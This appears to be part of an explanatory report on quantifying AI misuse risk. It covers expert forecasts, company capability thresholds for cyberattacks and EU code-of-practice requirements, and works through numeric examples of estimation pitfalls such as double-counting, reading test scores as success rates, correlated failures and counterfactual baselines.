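The broadest recent forecast covers all harm from AI. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If the risk were constant, the experts' 62% would mean about 4% a year. The death threshold is close to California's, but the damage threshold is 100 times as high. The 4% is too broad to use as an estimate for deliberate misuse, because the question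 also includes accidents, and respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

### What a threshold settles

A threshold sets in advance what a company must do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. People can use a threshold without agreeing on a probability. Someone who puts the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 1% could both want strong safeguards on a model that can guide a novice through making a virus. Thresholds are also easier to agree on before a company has a finished product it wants to sell.

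European law takes both lower barriers and wider exposure into account. According to *Recital 110* of the AI Act, the risk from general-purpose models grows with their capabilities and reach, and also depends on their access to tools. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show they comply with the act, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors as part of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. Its list of risk sources includes the number of users and the offence-defence balance, which covers how many people might misuse the model and how able and motivated they are.

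Companies that sign the code commit to modelling and estimating each serious risk. They then choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to release the model. The code therefore requires companies to consider most of the factors in the four-factor equation, but doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability.

The companies' own thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues set out the rules on cyberattacks in the versions they examined in July 2026:

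| Company and version | Threshold for cyberattacks, in brief | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets | What the model can do |
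| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Expected harm |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None, after an earlier version had left the matter undecided | – |

A model could pass OpenAI's "High" threshold without passing Google DeepMind's, for example if few attackers could get access to the model. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra reflected what the company thought the model could do and which safeguards it needed, not how many additional attacks to expect.

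OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons also uses a baseline, the tools available in 2021. As quoted in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the threshold depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with those tools. The fixed date avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with each new release.

The main weakness of a capability threshold is that it can't show whether the required safeguards are sufficient. Without an estimate of the harm, nobody can tell whether the safeguards have reduced it enough. Anterola and colleagues try to provide such an estimate for cyberattacks. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, then calculate how much a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut attackers' effective access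 to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

That figure implies that public release would add roughly $67 billion a year. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative, so the result mainly shows how strict access controls might have to be.

It is also unclear how much added harm should count as too much. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* gives a 10% increase in cybercrime as one possible limit. A percentage limit means little until people agree on what to measure, since 10% of $500 billion is $50 billion, while 10% of the nearly $21 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 is about $2.1 billion.

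*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends basing thresholds on Bayesian networks, which link the parts of a risk with probabilities. SaferAI's models are already Bayesian networks. Analysts can start with expert judgement and update the estimates as real incidents occur, which would be a clear improvement on a fixed threshold.

### Counting one effect twice

Lower barriers and a wider attack surface can each increase the harm from the other, so it is easy to count the same attacks under both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there would be 100 successful attacks a year without AI. Lower barriers alone would raise this to 150, and a wider attack surface alone would raise it to 140. Together they raise it to 230, which is 130 more than without AI, because some newcomers succeed only by using the new entry points.

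A researcher who studies barriers might compare the 230 attacks with the 140 that would occur if barriers hadn't fallen, and attribute 90 attacks to lower barriers. A researcher who studies the attack surface might compare the 230 with the 150 that would occur if the surface hadn't widened, and attribute 80 attacks to the wider surface. Each comparison is correct, but adding their results to get 170 double-counts the 40 attacks that needed both changes.

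One solution is to average over the order in which the changes happen. Lower barriers add 50 attacks if they come before the wider surface and 90 if they come after it, for an average of 70. The wider surface adds 40 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, for an average of 60. The two averages add up to 130, the full increase from both changes. Murray and colleagues use a version of this method, called the Shapley value, to divide uplift among their four factors.

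The same mistake can happen within a single attack. In the ransomware scenario, poor backups make it easier for the gang to do damage at more than one stage. The researchers had already accounted for poor backups when estimating how easily the gang could move through the network, so they tried not to count them again at the encryption stage.

### Treating test scores as success rates

A model that completes six out of ten simulated attacks doesn't have a 60% chance of breaking into a real company, and even on the test it has no single success rate. Claude Mythos Preview completed six out of ten attempts at a 32-step AI Security Institute test, up from three out of ten in an earlier evaluation. GPT-5.5 completed two out of ten, but with so few attempts its true rate on the test could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Scores also rise when testers let a model use more computing power.

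The test also gives the model a fixed way into the network. If a real attacker gained that access in only 5% of attempts and then had a 60% chance of completing the rest, the overall chance of success would be 3%.

The gap is wider in biology. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviewed hundreds of papers on AI and biosecurity. The review mainly concerns what the tests measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk (Turner, 2026, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*). After estimating how many people could make a virus, Righetti's model still needs three figures that a virology test doesn't measure: the share who would be caught, the share who would try, and the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%.

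### Assuming that failures are independent

Sharing a model can make simultaneous failures far more likely, even when only part of the risk is shared. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI assistant that has a 1% chance of being taken over in a given year. If the takeovers are independent, the chance of at least five in the same year is about one in 40 million. If half of each hospital's risk instead comes from a flaw in a shared model that would expose all ten at once, the chance is about one in 200. Each hospital's own risk is 1% in both cases, so checking the hospitals one at a time would not reveal the difference.

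Assuming that the number of attackers and their chance of success are independent can also distort an estimate made by multiplying their averages. Suppose AI either helps attackers a little, so that 100 of them each have a 1% chance of success, or helps them a lot, so that 300 of them each have a 3% chance. If the two cases are equally likely, the average number of attackers is 200 and the average chance is 2%, and multiplying these gives four successes. But the first case produces an average of one success and the second an average of nine, so the true average is five.

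SaferAI partly avoids this problem by taking the values for all four factors in each simulation run from the same expert. An expert who expects AI to help a lot tends to give high values for all of them. Its models otherwise treat the factors as independent.

### Attacks that would have happened anyway

Losses from cybercrime were rising before attackers had capable AI agents, and forecasters expect them to keep rising even if AI improves slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected Americans to report losing $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly and $46 billion if it progresses slowly.

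For deciding whether to slow AI down, the $24 billion difference between the two scenarios is a better figure than the full $49 billion rise from $21 billion to $70 billion, since not all of that rise comes from rapid progress in AI. The $24 billion leaves out whatever AI contributes in the slow scenario, where it is still a capable assistant. Estimating AI's total effect would require a forecast for a world without it.

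### From many small attacks to one severe incident

Yearly losses can be large without any single incident being severe, as with scams. If AI made the ransomware attacks in SaferAI's baseline ten times as common, they would cost more than $1 billion a year, but none would come close to California's threshold for a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare a yearly total with that threshold and acknowledge the mismatch.

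Severe incidents can matter even when typical ones are small, because a few very large events can account for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts probably couldn't judge such events well by thinking about averages. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a certain amount.

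GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates this kind of probability directly. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that at least one self-spreading program would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most advanced exploits.

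The effect of a tripling depends on the baseline, which is very uncertain. NotPetya, in 2017, appears to be the only worm in the past ten years to do that much damage. One event in ten years suggests a yearly chance of about 10%, which would triple to 30%. But a single event is compatible with a true yearly chance anywhere from well under 1% to more than 40%. For the rarest and most damaging attacks, people can therefore disagree more about the risk without AI than about how much AI multiplies it.
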